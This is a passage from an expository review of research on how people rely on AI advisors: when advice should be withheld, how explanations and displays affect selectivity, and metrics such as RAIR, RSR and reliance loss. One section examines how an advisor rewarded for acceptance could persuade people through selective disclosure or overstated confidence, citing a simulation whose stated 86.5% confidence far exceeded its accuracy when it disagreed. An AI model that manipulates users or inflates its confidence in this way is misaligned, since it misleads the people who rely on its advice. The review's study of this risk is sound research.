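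The calculation above assumes that whether the doctor follows the advice at the second visit is independent of whether they followed it at the first. Suppose instead that some doctors follow all advice and others follow none. Then nobody starts the new drug without also lowering the dose, and recommending the new drug earns 80 + 10θ points, which is at least as good as the standard drug at every θ. So even when average adherence is the same, the best advice can depend on whether adherence varies between decisions or between people. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet prove their results for adherence that varies between decisions and leave the other case open. They also show how to use a different θ for each situation, which would suit a doctor who is more willing to adjust a dose than to try a new drug.

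### Learning θ from logs

The obvious way to estimate θ is to count. Faros, Dave and Malikopoulos (2023), in *A Q-learning Approach for Adherence-Aware Recommendations*, update the estimate after each decision. If the estimate after n decisions is θₙ, the next one is

θₙ₊₁ = (n · θₙ + y) / (n + 1),

where y is 1 if the person took the recommended action and 0 if they took the baseline action. Their algorithm uses this running average while it learns by trial and error how valuable each action is. It requires the designer to know the baseline already, and the baseline must prescribe one definite action in each situation. Otherwise the algorithm could not tell a followed recommendation from a habit.

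Grand-Clément and Pauphilet point out that θ cannot be estimated from cases where the recommendation matches the baseline, even when the baseline is known. Suppose a log contains 100 recommendations, of which 80 match what the doctor would have done anyway. The doctor follows 10 of the other 20, so agreement is 90% but θ is 50%. In the two-visit example, a designer who mistook the 90% for θ would have the advisor recommend the new drug, expecting 82.7 points but getting 67.5.

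The designer does not need to know θ exactly. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet prove that if θ lies in a range, the advice with the best worst case is the advice that suits the lowest value in the range. If the doctor's θ were between 0.8 and 0.95, the cautious choice would be the standard drug.

The baseline is harder to measure because it may change as people use the advisor. In an experiment by Noti and Chen, people who never saw the algorithm's estimates gave defendants a risk of zero in 10.5% of predictions, and those predictions were more accurate than their average. The algorithm never predicted zero, and people who saw its estimate after every prediction almost stopped giving zero as their own first answer. A baseline recorded before people used the advisor would no longer describe how they predict on their own.

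### When should the advisor stay silent?

That experiment tested whether an advisor can learn when to give advice. Noti and Chen recruited 1,096 people online, and each predicted the risk for 50 defendants. For each defendant, participants first made their own estimate. A separate program, the advising policy, then decided whether to show them the algorithm's estimate, and those who saw it could revise their own.

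Noti and Chen trained the policy on 6,250 predictions from an earlier study, each labelled by whether the algorithm's estimate was more accurate than the person's. They compared it with four alternatives. One never showed the advice, one always did, and one showed it at random. The fourth used the true outcomes to show the advice exactly when it was more accurate than the person's first estimate. In the table, the timing is right when the system shows advice that is more accurate than the first estimate or withholds advice that is not. The accuracy score is 1 minus the squared error, so higher is better.

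| When people saw the advice | Timing was right | Accuracy score | People adopted the advice exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 52.5% | 0.719 | – |
| Always | 42.0% | 0.770 | 30.5% |
| At random | 58.4% | 0.755 | 68.3% |
| When the learned policy chose | 74.1% | 0.781 | 73.5% |
| Exactly when it was better | 100% | 0.825 | 72.3% |

(The last column leaves out cases where the person's first estimate already equalled the advice.)

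The learned policy showed advice for only 37% of predictions, yet people did better with it than when they always saw the advice. On one measure they roughly matched the algorithm alone, which scored about 0.80, and on another they did slightly better than it. Showing advice at exactly the right times would have improved their results a good deal more. With the policy, people rated 23% of harmless defendants high-risk, down from 38% when they always saw the advice, but they also rated 51% of violators low-risk, up from 42%.

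The row for random timing shows that acceptance can be a misleading measure of success. People in this group adopted the advice more than twice as often as people who always saw it, although it came from the same algorithm and was no better. Their final predictions were also less accurate. Within this group, those who happened to see advice less often accepted a larger share of it. Noti and Chen call this a scarcity effect, but caution that other differences between the groups may also have contributed to the gap in adoption.

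An advisor can also take account of how likely the person is to accept its advice and how much attention a disagreement will cost them. Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang (2024), in *The Value of AI Advice*, build all of this into training. Let p be the estimated probability that an expert accepts a piece of advice that contradicts their first judgment, and let α be the cost of the time they spend thinking it over. The expected loss from giving the advice is

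p · (loss if the advice prevails) + (1 − p) · (loss if the first judgment prevails) + α.

If the advisor stays silent, the loss is that of the person's first judgment. The advisor should therefore speak only if p times the expected improvement is greater than α. For example, suppose an error adds 1 to the loss, considering a disagreement adds α = 0.1, and the advisor is right in 80% of disagreements over a yes-or-no question. Switching to the advice then prevents 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 errors on average, so the advisor should speak if p is above 1/6.

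Training an advisor on this loss changes what it learns as well as when it gives advice. Wolczynski and colleagues simulated a heart specialist who diagnosed 90% of men and 60% of women correctly but was 97.5% confident about everyone. Most of the patients were men, but 65% of the trained advisor's disagreements were about women's diagnoses. For women, the specialist accepted this advisor's advice nearly twice as often as advice from an advisor trained only for accuracy. The simulated specialist accepted advice according to a formula based on earlier studies, so the result shows that the method works if people behave as the formula predicts.

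*The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment on how people react when an AI system withholds advice. The 455 participants analysed each made eight personal finance decisions, choosing an option before the system responded and then confirming or changing it. Each problem had two good options, and the system only ever recommended a good one. The control group received advice every time. The researchers told the other group that the system would give recommendations when it judged them beneficial, but it actually withheld advice on two decisions chosen at random from the third to the sixth. Both groups received advice on the last two decisions, where the researchers measured how often people switched to the recommended option.

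The effect of silence depended on how people rated their own financial skills. Among the 115 participants who rated themselves highest, acceptance was 38.2% in the control group and 53.3% in the group that had experienced silence. Among the rest, it was 73.4% and 68.1%, a fall small enough to be chance. The difference between the two effects was statistically clear. People's actual accuracy did not predict how they responded to silence.

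The researchers attribute the result to mental effort. Self-rated experts who had experienced silence reported less effort than those in the control group, averaging 2.1 against 2.6 on a five-point scale, while other participants reported no difference. Reduced effort seems to be at most a small part of the explanation, because it accounts for only 2.3 percentage points of the increase in acceptance in the statistical model. The change in acceptance over time is more informative. When their first answer was wrong, self-rated experts in both groups initially accepted advice about equally often, but acceptance later fell to 41% in the control group and rose slightly to 67% in the group that experienced silence. Occasional silence apparently kept these people paying attention to the advice.

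However, the control group also differed in that, on two decisions, people were advised to switch to the other good option even if they had already chosen well. Needless disagreement might itself put experts off, although the researchers looked for signs of this and found none. The advice was also never bad, so the experiment cannot show whether the experts who became more receptive were also more discriminating, or whether they would have accepted a deliberately planted error just as readily.

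### Does rewarding acceptance teach an advisor to persuade?

Even if acceptance is valuable, an advisor rewarded for it could learn to win agreement without improving decisions. It could recommend whatever people would have done anyway. In the two-visit example, always recommending the standard drug would get complete agreement but have no influence. The advisor could also make the same advice more convincing, for instance by repeating facts that the receiver already knows, which correlation neglect would lead the receiver to count again. Amin and colleagues cite theoretical work showing that a persuader can exploit this bias to manipulate beliefs.

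None of the methods described above rewards acceptance by itself. Noti and Chen train their policy on whether the advice beats the person's first estimate. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet treat θ as fixed, so their method gives no reward for raising it. In the 2024 method of Wolczynski and colleagues, acceptance affects the loss only by multiplying the improvement that the advice would bring. If the advice is more likely to do harm than good, a higher chance of acceptance strengthens the case for withholding it.

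This is a good reply to the simplest version of the objection. It also isn't always suspicious to adapt advice so that people will follow it. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet cite a study of Alibaba's warehouses, where an algorithm recommended box sizes without accounting for workers' ability to fold or compress some items. When researchers changed the recommendations for orders that workers were likely to overrule, non-adherence fell by 19.3% and packing time fell by 4.5%.

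But an advisor can mislead people even when its reward depends on outcomes. In a second simulation by Wolczynski and colleagues, a missed case of heart disease carried three times the penalty of a false alarm. When the advisor disagreed with the specialist, it almost always diagnosed heart disease. It corrected 70% of the specialist's missed cases and reduced the total penalty for errors, but it caused so many false alarms that the specialist made 17.6% more errors overall.

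The advisor stated a confidence in each recommendation, and the simulated specialist was more likely to accept advice given with higher confidence. When it disagreed with the specialist, its stated confidence averaged 86.5%, but it was right only 35% of the time. The advisor was not inventing these figures. Each was the accuracy of the rule behind the recommendation, measured over all the training cases that the rule covered. The specialist, however, needed to know how often the rule was right when the two of them disagreed, which was much less often. (An advisor trained only for accuracy was worse in this respect, at 95.5% and 34%.)

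The advice could still have been worth following. If a missed case is three times as bad as a false alarm, it is right to diagnose the disease whenever its probability is above 25%. The advisor could honestly have said that the patient had about a one-in-three chance of heart disease and that this was enough to act on. A specialist who weighed the two errors differently could then have declined for good reasons. Given a stated confidence of 86.5%, that specialist would probably have accepted the advice because they overestimated the chance of disease.

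As a safeguard, Noti and Chen suggest keeping the program that estimates risk separate from the one that decides whether to show the estimate. The first can then be trained only for accuracy, so it isn't rewarded for distorting its estimates to influence people. This prevents false statements, but a system can also persuade by choosing which true statements to make, much as Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor does by choosing what to investigate. The safeguard therefore also depends on what the second program is trained to do. Noti and Chen train it for accuracy, but if it were trained to get advice accepted, it could persuade people by showing the same estimates selectively.

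Designers have their own reasons to want more compliance, and Grand-Clément and Pauphilet suggest that raising θ, how often people follow the advice, is always beneficial. They prove that the best achievable result never falls as θ rises, but the proof assumes that the advisor has a correct model of the problem and adjusts its advice to θ. In another of their examples, the recommended policy is flawed, and a person who follows it only some of the time does better than one who always or never follows it. Raising θ to 1 in that case would remove the deviations that compensate for the advisor's mistakes.

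None of these studies trained an advisor on acceptance alone and tested it on people, so they don't show how far such an advisor would drift towards persuasion. A designer can still check for the problem seen in the heart-disease simulation by comparing the advisor's stated confidence with its accuracy in the cases where it gave advice that differed from the person's first judgment. This requires a log of the person's first judgment, what the advisor displayed and how the case turned out.

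## Do explanations and interface changes make people more selective?

Even an advisor that offers advice at the right times will sometimes be wrong, and it is then up to users to reject its advice. Designers often try to help by showing more information, such as the reasons for a recommendation or the separate assessments behind it. A display makes people more selective if they accept more good advice without accepting more bad advice. We cannot tell whether this has happened from the accuracy of their decisions alone, because people who accept more of both will also do better if the advisor is usually right.

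### More detail about used-car prices

Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asked 240 people to judge whether used cars were overpriced. Each person saw the photographs, specifications and asking prices of 16 cars, along with an AI model's verdict on each price. One group saw only this overall verdict from the AI. A second group also saw two of the model's partial verdicts, one based only on the photographs and the other only on the specifications. A third saw the overall verdict with a written explanation, and a fourth saw all three verdicts, each with an explanation. Three car experts supplied the right answers, and the researchers chose the cars so that the overall verdict was right 75% of the time.

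| Display | Accepted right advice | Accepted wrong advice | Difference (points) | Participants were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall verdict | 67.8% | 56.2% | 11.6 | 61.8% |
| With partial verdicts | 72.1% | 63.6% | 8.5 | 63.1% |
| With an explanation | 71.9% | 60.0% | 11.9 | 63.9% |
| With both | 77.4% | 64.6% | 12.8 | 66.9% |

People who saw the fullest display were right 66.9% of the time, compared with 61.8% for those who saw only the overall verdict. They accepted 9.6 points more of the right advice and 8.4 points more of the wrong advice, so the difference between the two acceptance rates hardly changed. Their accuracy was still 5.1 points higher because three quarters of the advice was right. Accepting more of the right advice added 7.2 points, and accepting more of the wrong advice subtracted 2.1.

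The gain therefore depended on the advisor usually being right. If it had been right only 40% of the time and people had accepted its advice at the same rates, the fullest display would have lowered their accuracy from 53.4% to 52.2%. With the actual advisor, someone who accepted every verdict would have been right 75% of the time, more often than any of the four groups.

Explanations did slightly better than partial verdicts. Averaged over the other conditions, partial verdicts lowered the rejection of wrong advice from 41.9% to 35.8%. Explanations lowered it from 40.0% to 37.7%, which could be due to chance, and raised the acceptance of right advice by about as much as partial verdicts did. But only a quarter of the verdicts were wrong, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect on how often people rejected them. Mishra and colleagues also found no sign that explanations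 affected the acceptance of right and wrong advice differently.

When the partial verdicts agreed with each other, showing them raised the acceptance of right advice from 70.8% to 80.0% but cut the rejection of wrong advice from 37.5% to 25.0%. When they conflicted, showing them made almost no difference. The researchers had arranged for the overall verdict to be right equally often in both cases, so it was no more likely to be right when the partial verdicts agreed.

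This looks like spurious acceptance, and correlation neglect could explain it, since both partial verdicts came from one model and could share its mistakes. However, nobody told the participants which verdicts were right, so they could not learn that agreement was uninformative. Agreement between two assessments often indicates accuracy in ordinary life, so some participants may have been making a reasonable guess that was useless in this experiment.

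### Must an explanation let people check the answer?

Fok and Weld offer a reason why explanations often disappoint. They argue that an explanation helps people do better than either they or the advisor could alone only to the extent that it lets them verify the answer. Suppose an advisor says a maze has a way out and draws a route. Anyone can check the answer by tracing the route, which is much quicker than solving the maze. If the advisor says there is no way out, a route that runs into a wall doesn't prove it, because another route might work. An advisor might also call a film review positive and highlight its praise for the special effects. The highlighting shows how the advisor reached its answer, but people can't verify the answer from it, because the review may go on to call the film terrible.

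An advisor that people can check may be useful even if it is usually wrong. In one of Fok and Weld's examples, a person can label 80% of images correctly and an advisor only 10%. If the person can verify every answer, they can accept the advisor's correct labels and label the rest themselves, which makes them right 82% of the time. The car buyers could not check the system's verdict in this way. Mishra and colleagues point out that the explanations described how the system had reached its verdict but gave no further evidence about the car.

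Fok and Weld also list 29 tasks from earlier experiments. In five of them, the explanations allowed verification, and people working with the advisor always did better than either people or the advisor alone. This happened in only three of the other 24 tasks, and in those three it also happened without the explanations. However, Fok and Weld themselves decided which explanations allowed verification, after the results were known.

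Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, reject the claim that explanations have to be verifiable. They treat an explanation as information and value it by how much it can improve decisions. A system computes its explanation from the details of the case and its own recommendation, so an ideal decision-maker who already has both can learn nothing more from it. Real people can benefit because they don't extract everything from the details themselves, and the possible benefit depends on how much useful information their unaided decisions leave unused.

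On this view, information can help users even if it doesn't let them verify a particular answer. For example, suppose an advisor is right about 95% of adult patients and 55% of children, while a physician is right about 70% of both. If 80% of the patients are adults, a physician who follows all the advice will be right 87% of the time. A physician who is shown the advisor's accuracy for each group could follow its advice for adults, use their own judgment for children, and be right 90% of the time.

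Guo and colleagues tested their approach on data from two earlier experiments. In one, people judged whether product reviews were positive. The explanations contained almost no useful information beyond what people's own decisions already reflected, and their measured effects on accuracy ranged from −2 to +1 percentage points. In the other, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews, which they did poorly on their own. Showing them similar reviews raised their accuracy by 8 percentage points, and highlighting the words that had influenced the model raised it by 10.

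But highlighting random words also raised accuracy by 7 points. Random highlights don't verify an answer or provide information about the review, so neither theory explains this gain. People may have read more carefully or just followed the advisor more often, as the car buyers did.

The two positions are closer than they appear. Fok and Weld accept an advisor's past accuracy as a reason to rely on it, and they expect explanations to do better than displays of accuracy or confidence. They probably wouldn't count the note about adults and children as an explanation. Guo and colleagues' account is more general, because it covers both kinds of information and also predicts that a verifiable explanation will be useless to someone who already knows the answer. For designers, verifiability is still a good test of an explanation of a single recommendation.

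### Do people check the reasons they receive?

People can also rely on an explanation instead of checking the evidence. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave 208 people an AI system's verdicts on eight factual claims, half of them wrong. Participants could accept each verdict or say that the claim needed more research. Everyone could click to open the two documents behind each verdict. One group also read an explanation of the verdict, another read an explanation of the system's uncertainty, and a third saw only the verdict and the system's certainty as a percentage.

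Participants accepted 73.4% of the right verdicts and 35.7% of the wrong ones, a much larger difference than among the car buyers. The difference was between 36 and 40 points in all three groups, so explanations did not detectably change how selective people were. But they did reduce checking. Without a written explanation, 83% of people opened every document, compared with 55% and 57% in the other two groups.

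This fits the idea that people can be selective when they have evidence to check, but it doesn't test the idea directly, because Warren and colleagues had no group without the documents. Superficial cues also still influenced some participants who had the evidence. The researchers had hidden where the documents came from, and these participants took the presence of statistics as a sign of a respectable source.

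People sometimes look at an explanation but don't change what they do. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), eye-tracking showed that explanations drew people's attention away from the shift plan, but the explanations did not significantly change how much advice people accepted or how confident they were. The researchers concluded that the explanations mainly reassured people. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found that, in visual reasoning tasks, most of the gain in accuracy came from the AI's prediction, with no significant differences among the kinds of support added to it.

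People who read an AI's reasons find some faults much more easily than others. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed each of 800 people one AI judgment about whether the behaviour in a pictured situation was morally acceptable, along with the model's reasoning, and asked whether the reasoning contained an error. The researchers had inserted errors into most of the reasoning. Readers reported an error in 69% of the explanations with contradictions and 66% of those with invented details, but in only 39% of those that omitted an important step. They also reported errors in 16% of the sound explanations, so they probably noticed fewer of the inserted errors than they reported. Omissions were the most common fault in the unaltered reasoning of six AI models.

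Confident wording lowered readers' odds of reporting an error by about 39%, but it did not change how much they agreed with the judgment or how much they said they trusted the system. A survey of trust would not have detected this effect. Readers who agreed with a judgment also tended to trust the system more and report fewer errors. Park and colleagues interpret this as people scrutinising reasoning less when they like its conclusion. But readers were asked about errors first, so finding one may instead have made them less willing to agree.

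### Advisors that share the user's reasons

Moral and personal questions may have no correct answer to verify, but people can still ask whether they share an advisor's reasons. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) separated an advisor's reasons from its decision. They gave 121 people a questionnaire about their values and used the answers to construct three advisors for each person. Suppose someone who puts family first asks whether to turn down a promotion to spend more time with their children. One advisor recommends turning it down because being present is a way of caring for them. The second gives the same advice, but because it leaves the person free for a bigger offer later. The third recommends taking the promotion because the money will support the family.

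Participants read three advisors' replies to each of eight dilemmas and chose which advisor they would want to ask. They chose the advisor that shared their reasons but not their decision 40% of the time, the one that shared both 31% of the time, and the one that shared only their decision 29% of the time. The researchers suggest that people may value an alternative that starts from what they care about.

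The design allows a simpler explanation. In each dilemma, two advisors recommended the option that the person's questionnaire answers implied they would favour, and only one recommended the other option. If people had ignored the reasons and preferred the other option 40% of the time, the third advisor would have received 40% of the choices and the other two about 30% each, which is almost exactly what happened. The two advisors that made the same recommendation for different reasons were chosen about equally often, which suggests that sharing people's reasons had little effect. A fourth advisor, recommending the other option for reasons the person did not share, would have helped to distinguish the two explanations.

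The experiment also measured only hypothetical choices of advisor, so it does not show whose advice people would follow. When participants considered the same advisors for new tasks, they no longer preferred the one that shared only their reasons. For the same six tasks, they declined to consult any advisor in 12% of choices and declined to let any advisor act on their behalf in 38%.

### Changing the display according to trust

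Unlike the displays described so far, those tested in *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) changed with the person's trust in the advisor. Laypeople each answered 30 science questions, and doctors each diagnosed 30 patients from written symptoms. For each one, they gave a first answer, saw the advisor's answer and its stated confidence, and gave a final answer. They then learned the right answer and rated their trust in the advisor from 0 to 10.

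The researchers first confirmed that people's trust in the advisor was related to whether they followed it when it disagreed with their first answer. Doctors accepted 26% of the advisor's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low, compared with 40% when it was higher.

When trust was below 5, the advisor added a few sentences supporting its answer, and when trust was above 8, it added one or two reasons why its answer might be wrong. Separate experiments compared each change with an advisor that never adapted, using groups of 30 laypeople or 20 doctors. The ranges below cover three settings: doctors, laypeople with an advisor whose stated confidence matched its accuracy, and laypeople with an overconfident advisor.

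| Added text | Error it was meant to reduce | Sum of both error rates | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supporting reasons at low trust | Rejecting right advice: fell 13–31% | Fell 9–38% | Rose 10–19% |
| Counter-arguments at high trust | Accepting wrong advice: fell 10–23% | Fell 19–36% | Rose 8–20% |

The third column shows whether people became more selective. It adds the share of right advice that people rejected to the share of wrong advice that they accepted, so a lower sum means they were more selective. If people accepted 10 points more of both right and wrong advice, the first share would fall by 10 points, the second would rise by 10, and the sum would stay the same. Here the sum fell. In the car study, which did not record first judgments, the equivalent sum fell only from 88.4% to 87.2%.

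Further evidence is that the supporting reasons helped most with the overconfident advisor. This advisor was right 64% of the time, while people answering the science questions alone were right 67% of the time. If their errors were independent, the advisor would have been right in only about 47% of disagreements, so accepting more of its advice indiscriminately would not have improved accuracy.

Explanations worked less well when they were always shown. Doctors who always saw supporting reasons became less accurate, perhaps because many of those reasons were misleading. Counter-arguments also helped less when people saw them every time. People may pay more attention to something that happens only on some decisions, such as the occasional silence that Wolczynski and colleagues tested.

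A pause could help even without new information. When people answering the science questions had high trust in the AI, making them wait ten seconds before their final answer reduced their acceptance of wrong advice and raised their accuracy. They apparently had relevant knowledge they were not using. When trust was low, a ten-second message saying the AI was thinking did not help.

Srinivasan and Thomason also tested supporting reasons and counter-arguments together with a real language model, Llama 3.1 8B. At moments of low or high trust, people's accuracy rose from 58.4% to 67.8%, and the sum of the two error rates fell from 83.5% to 68.2%. These comparisons are weakened by the possibility that the added text changed people's later trust, and so changed which moments the researchers counted. When they counted all disagreements, the improvements mostly remained but were smaller.

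A developer who only wants users to follow the AI's advice more often could also use this method, by keeping the supporting reasons for people with low trust and dropping the counter-arguments for people with high trust. Srinivasan and Thomason warn against using models of trust to manipulate people, and recommend telling users that the system is estimating their trust.

Outside an experiment, people rarely rate their trust after every decision or learn the right answer immediately. Srinivasan and Thomason therefore tried to estimate trust from each session's history, such as how often the advisor had recently been right. Estimates from the best of five methods had a correlation of 0.51 with people's own ratings. No method scored above 0.5 at detecting either low or high trust, on a scale where 1 means finding every such moment with no false alarms. An advisor that used these estimates would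 often add its arguments at the wrong time.

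## How is reliance measured when a person's first judgment is on record?

Researchers can find out what advice changed most directly by asking people for an answer before showing them the advice. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 did this. Researchers can then see which answers people changed and how often the change was an improvement. But several common measures give a good score to people who can't tell when the advisor is wrong.

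### The judge-advisor design

Psychologists developed the judge-advisor design to study how people use advice from other people. The "judge" gives a first judgment, receives the advice, and then gives a final judgment. Researchers now use the same steps with AI advisors. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), for example, participants read a profile of a person, made a yes-or-no prediction and rated their confidence. They then saw an AI system's prediction and explanation. To show that they had read the explanation, they had to pick out the features it highlighted before predicting again.

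Researchers set aside cases where the advice matches the first judgment because, as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out, they cannot infer reliance from them. When the two differ on a yes-or-no question, exactly one is right, so there are four possible outcomes:

| First judgment | Advice | Person keeps the first judgment | Person switches to the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Under-reliance | Correct AI reliance |
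| Right | Wrong | Correct self-reliance | Over-reliance |

### Common measures and what they miss

The switch fraction, like the reliance level, is the share of disagreements in which the person switches to the advice. Raees and Papangelis define it this way in their list of formulas, but elsewhere they describe it as a share of all decisions. If someone makes 150 decisions, disagrees with the advisor in 50 and switches in 20, the switch fraction is 40% under the first definition and 13% under the second.

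On either definition, the measure doesn't show whether the person switched in the right cases. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) illustrates the same problem with the share of all recommendations that people follow. Suppose an advisor is right two-thirds of the time and people follow two-thirds of its recommendations. They will be right every time if they reject only wrong recommendations, but just a third of the time if they reject only correct ones.

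For numerical answers, researchers use the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final − first) / (advice − first).

If a hospital manager first forecasts that a ward will need 100 beds, the advisor forecasts 120, and the manager settles on 115, the weight is 15/20, or 0.75. A weight of 0 means the manager ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it.

The formula divides by the gap between the advice and the first judgment, so it fails when the two are equal and is unstable when they are close. If the manager first forecast 100 beds, the advisor forecast 101 and the manager settled on 103, the weight would be 3. Researchers therefore drop or adjust some cases, and the result can depend on how they do this. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), people gave a personal AI system's forecasts an average weight of 0.41, after the researchers excluded gaps below five units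 and limited each weight to between 0 and 1. A regression, in which rounds with larger gaps count for more, gave 0.55.

An average weight also may not show whether people know when to follow advice. The ideal hospital manager described earlier, who gives the advice a weight of 0.8 on some days and 0.2 on others, would average 0.5 if both kinds of day were equally common. So would a manager who splits the difference every day. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI advice in pathology, the average weight was 0.51. Experts moved their assessments towards the advice whether following it would have improved or worsened them, which looks more like splitting the difference than like telling good advice from bad.

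Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed a pair of scores that take account of who was right:

- Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is the share of cases in which the person switches to the advice, out of those where the first judgment was wrong and the advice was right.
- Relative self-reliance (RSR) is the share of cases in which the person keeps the first judgment, out of those where it was right and the advice was wrong.

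Someone who always switches has a RAIR of 1 and an RSR of 0, while someone who never switches has the reverse. A person can therefore score perfectly on either measure without judging the advice. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), people who took longer to decide were better at keeping right answers against wrong advice but worse at accepting right advice. They may have followed the advisor less overall rather than more selectively.

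The sum of the two scores is more revealing because it stays the same if people's acceptance rates for right and wrong advice rise by the same amount, as does the sum of error rates in Srinivasan and Thomason's experiment. Switching at random gives a sum of 1, however often the person switches, and a higher sum means that the person accepts right advice more often than wrong advice.

Schemmer and colleagues tested their scores on 199 people who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The researchers chose the reviews so that the AI system classified half of them correctly. Without explanations, people had a RAIR of 29.6% and an RSR of 71.9%, which means they accepted 29.6% of the right advice and 28.1% of the wrong advice. They barely distinguished right advice from wrong and mostly kept their own answers, although the researchers took the high RSR as a sign that people could recognise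 wrong advice.

When the system highlighted the words behind its verdict, RAIR rose to 38.9% and RSR was 69.5%, for a sum of 108.3%. Each score has a standard error of about 3 points, so the higher sum could be due to chance. The accuracy figures are stronger evidence that the highlighting helped. Advice lowered participants' accuracy by 1.6 points without highlighting and raised it by 2.5 points with highlighting, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. Since the system was slightly less accurate than the participants on these reviews, following it more often at random would not have helped them.

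Other researchers use odds ratios instead of shares. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (Casolin, Salim and Newell, 2024) describes an odds ratio called automation bias, which is above 1 when people give up a correct first judgment for wrong advice more often than they keep it. This happens exactly when RSR is below 0.5, so a person who switches in most disagreements, picked at random, will appear biased. Like RSR, the ratio must be paired with a measure of how people respond to correct advice.

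### Reliance loss and discrimination loss

RAIR and RSR grade decisions by their outcomes, so they count a sensible decision as a mistake if it turns out badly. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, argue that this can also lead researchers to the wrong remedy. Suppose an advisor is right in 90 of 100 disagreements and nothing indicates which 90. A person who follows the advice in 95 of them, chosen at random, will be right about 86 times. Of their 14 errors, 9.5 on average come from accepting wrong advice and 4.5 from rejecting right advice. Because more of the errors come from accepting advice, the person seems to rely on the advisor too much, but they would be right 90 times if they always followed it.

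Guo and colleagues instead compare the person with an ideal receiver. They treat each decision as a choice between two recommendations, one from the advisor and one from the person's own first judgment. The reliance level γ is the probability that the person chooses the advisor's recommendation when the two differ. Their framework then uses four expected scores:

- The rational baseline, R₀, is the score from always following the advisor or always following the first judgment, whichever is better.
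- The rational benchmark, R, is the score of an ideal receiver who looks at each case and both recommendations, and chooses the one with the higher expected score.
- The benchmark at the observed reliance level, Rₘ, is the best score that anyone could get while following the advice in a share γ of disagreements. To calculate it, the researchers rank the disagreements by how much better the advisor is expected to do than the person, and accept the advice from the top of the list down until they reach that share.
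- The behavioural score, B, is what the person actually achieves.

The gap between the ideal and the actual score then splits into two parts:

reliance loss = (R − Rₘ) / (R − R₀)

discrimination loss = (Rₘ − B) / (R − R₀).

Reliance loss measures how much a receiver loses by following the advice too often or too rarely, and discrimination loss measures how much they lose by following it in the wrong cases. Both are divided by the most a receiver could gain by choosing case by case whether to follow the advice, so a loss of 1 cancels all of that gain.

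For example, suppose a physician and an advisor disagree about whether 100 X-rays show a fracture. The advisor is right about 90% of the 50 clear images and 30% of the 50 blurred ones. Always following the advice gives 45 + 15 = 60 right answers, and never following it gives 40, so the baseline is 60. An ideal receiver follows the advice only on the clear images and gets 45 + 35 = 80 right, which is the benchmark.

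Now suppose the physician follows the advice in a random 60% of cases. They get 0.6 × 60 + 0.4 × 40 = 52 right. At the same reliance level, they would do best by following the advice on all 50 clear images and 10 of the blurred ones, which gives 45 + 3 + 28 = 76. The physician's reliance loss is (80 − 76)/20 = 0.2, and their discrimination loss is (76 − 52)/20 = 1.2. The two losses add up to more than 1 because the physician does worse than the baseline.

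| How the physician uses the advice | Right answers | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss | RAIR | RSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows it on clear images only | 80 | 0 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.875 |
| Makes the best use of a 60% reliance level | 76 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Follows a random 60% | 52 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Follows a random 50% | 50 | 0 | 1.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Always follows it | 60 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

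The ideal receiver follows the advice in 50% of disagreements, so Guo and colleagues would call 50% the appropriate reliance level. But a physician who went from following the advice in a random 60% of disagreements to a random 50% would get two more answers wrong. Matching the ideal level helps only if the physician can tell which advice to follow.

The last row shows why the two losses have to be read together. A physician who always follows the advice has no discrimination loss, because there is only one way to follow all of it. So a low discrimination loss is evidence of discrimination only if the person follows some of the advice and rejects the rest.

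The benchmark is also hard to estimate from real data. In the example, anyone can see whether an image is blurred, and the advisor's accuracy on blurred and unblurred images is known. But in an experiment with written reviews, every case is different, so nobody can observe how often the advisor is right about cases exactly like it. Guo and colleagues therefore calculate two versions. The first treats the recorded cases as the only possible ones, so the ideal receiver in effect knows the answer to each. The second groups similar cases and gives a lower estimate.

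The generous version can assign a loss even to perfect behaviour. In the X-ray example, it would set the benchmark at 100 right answers instead of 80. The physician who follows the advice on clear images only, which is the best anyone could do, would then have a reliance loss of 0.25 and a discrimination loss of 0.25. Guo and colleagues used the generous version for their main results but report that the other version supports the same conclusions.

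### Signal detection

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how well people tell a signal from noise, offers another way to separate discrimination from a general willingness to accept advice. Here, the hit rate is the share of right advice that the person accepts when it contradicts their first judgment, which is RAIR. The false-alarm rate is the share of wrong advice that they accept, which is 1 − RSR. The two measures are

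d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)],

where z converts a rate into standard deviations on a normal curve, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. A higher d′ means better discrimination. A negative c means that the person leans towards accepting advice, and a positive c means that they lean towards rejecting it.

The physician who follows a random 60% of the advice has a hit rate and a false-alarm rate of 0.6, so their d′ is 0 and their c is about −0.25. This matches the earlier conclusion that they have no discrimination and lean slightly towards acceptance. The physician who follows the advice only on clear images has a d′ of about 1.8.

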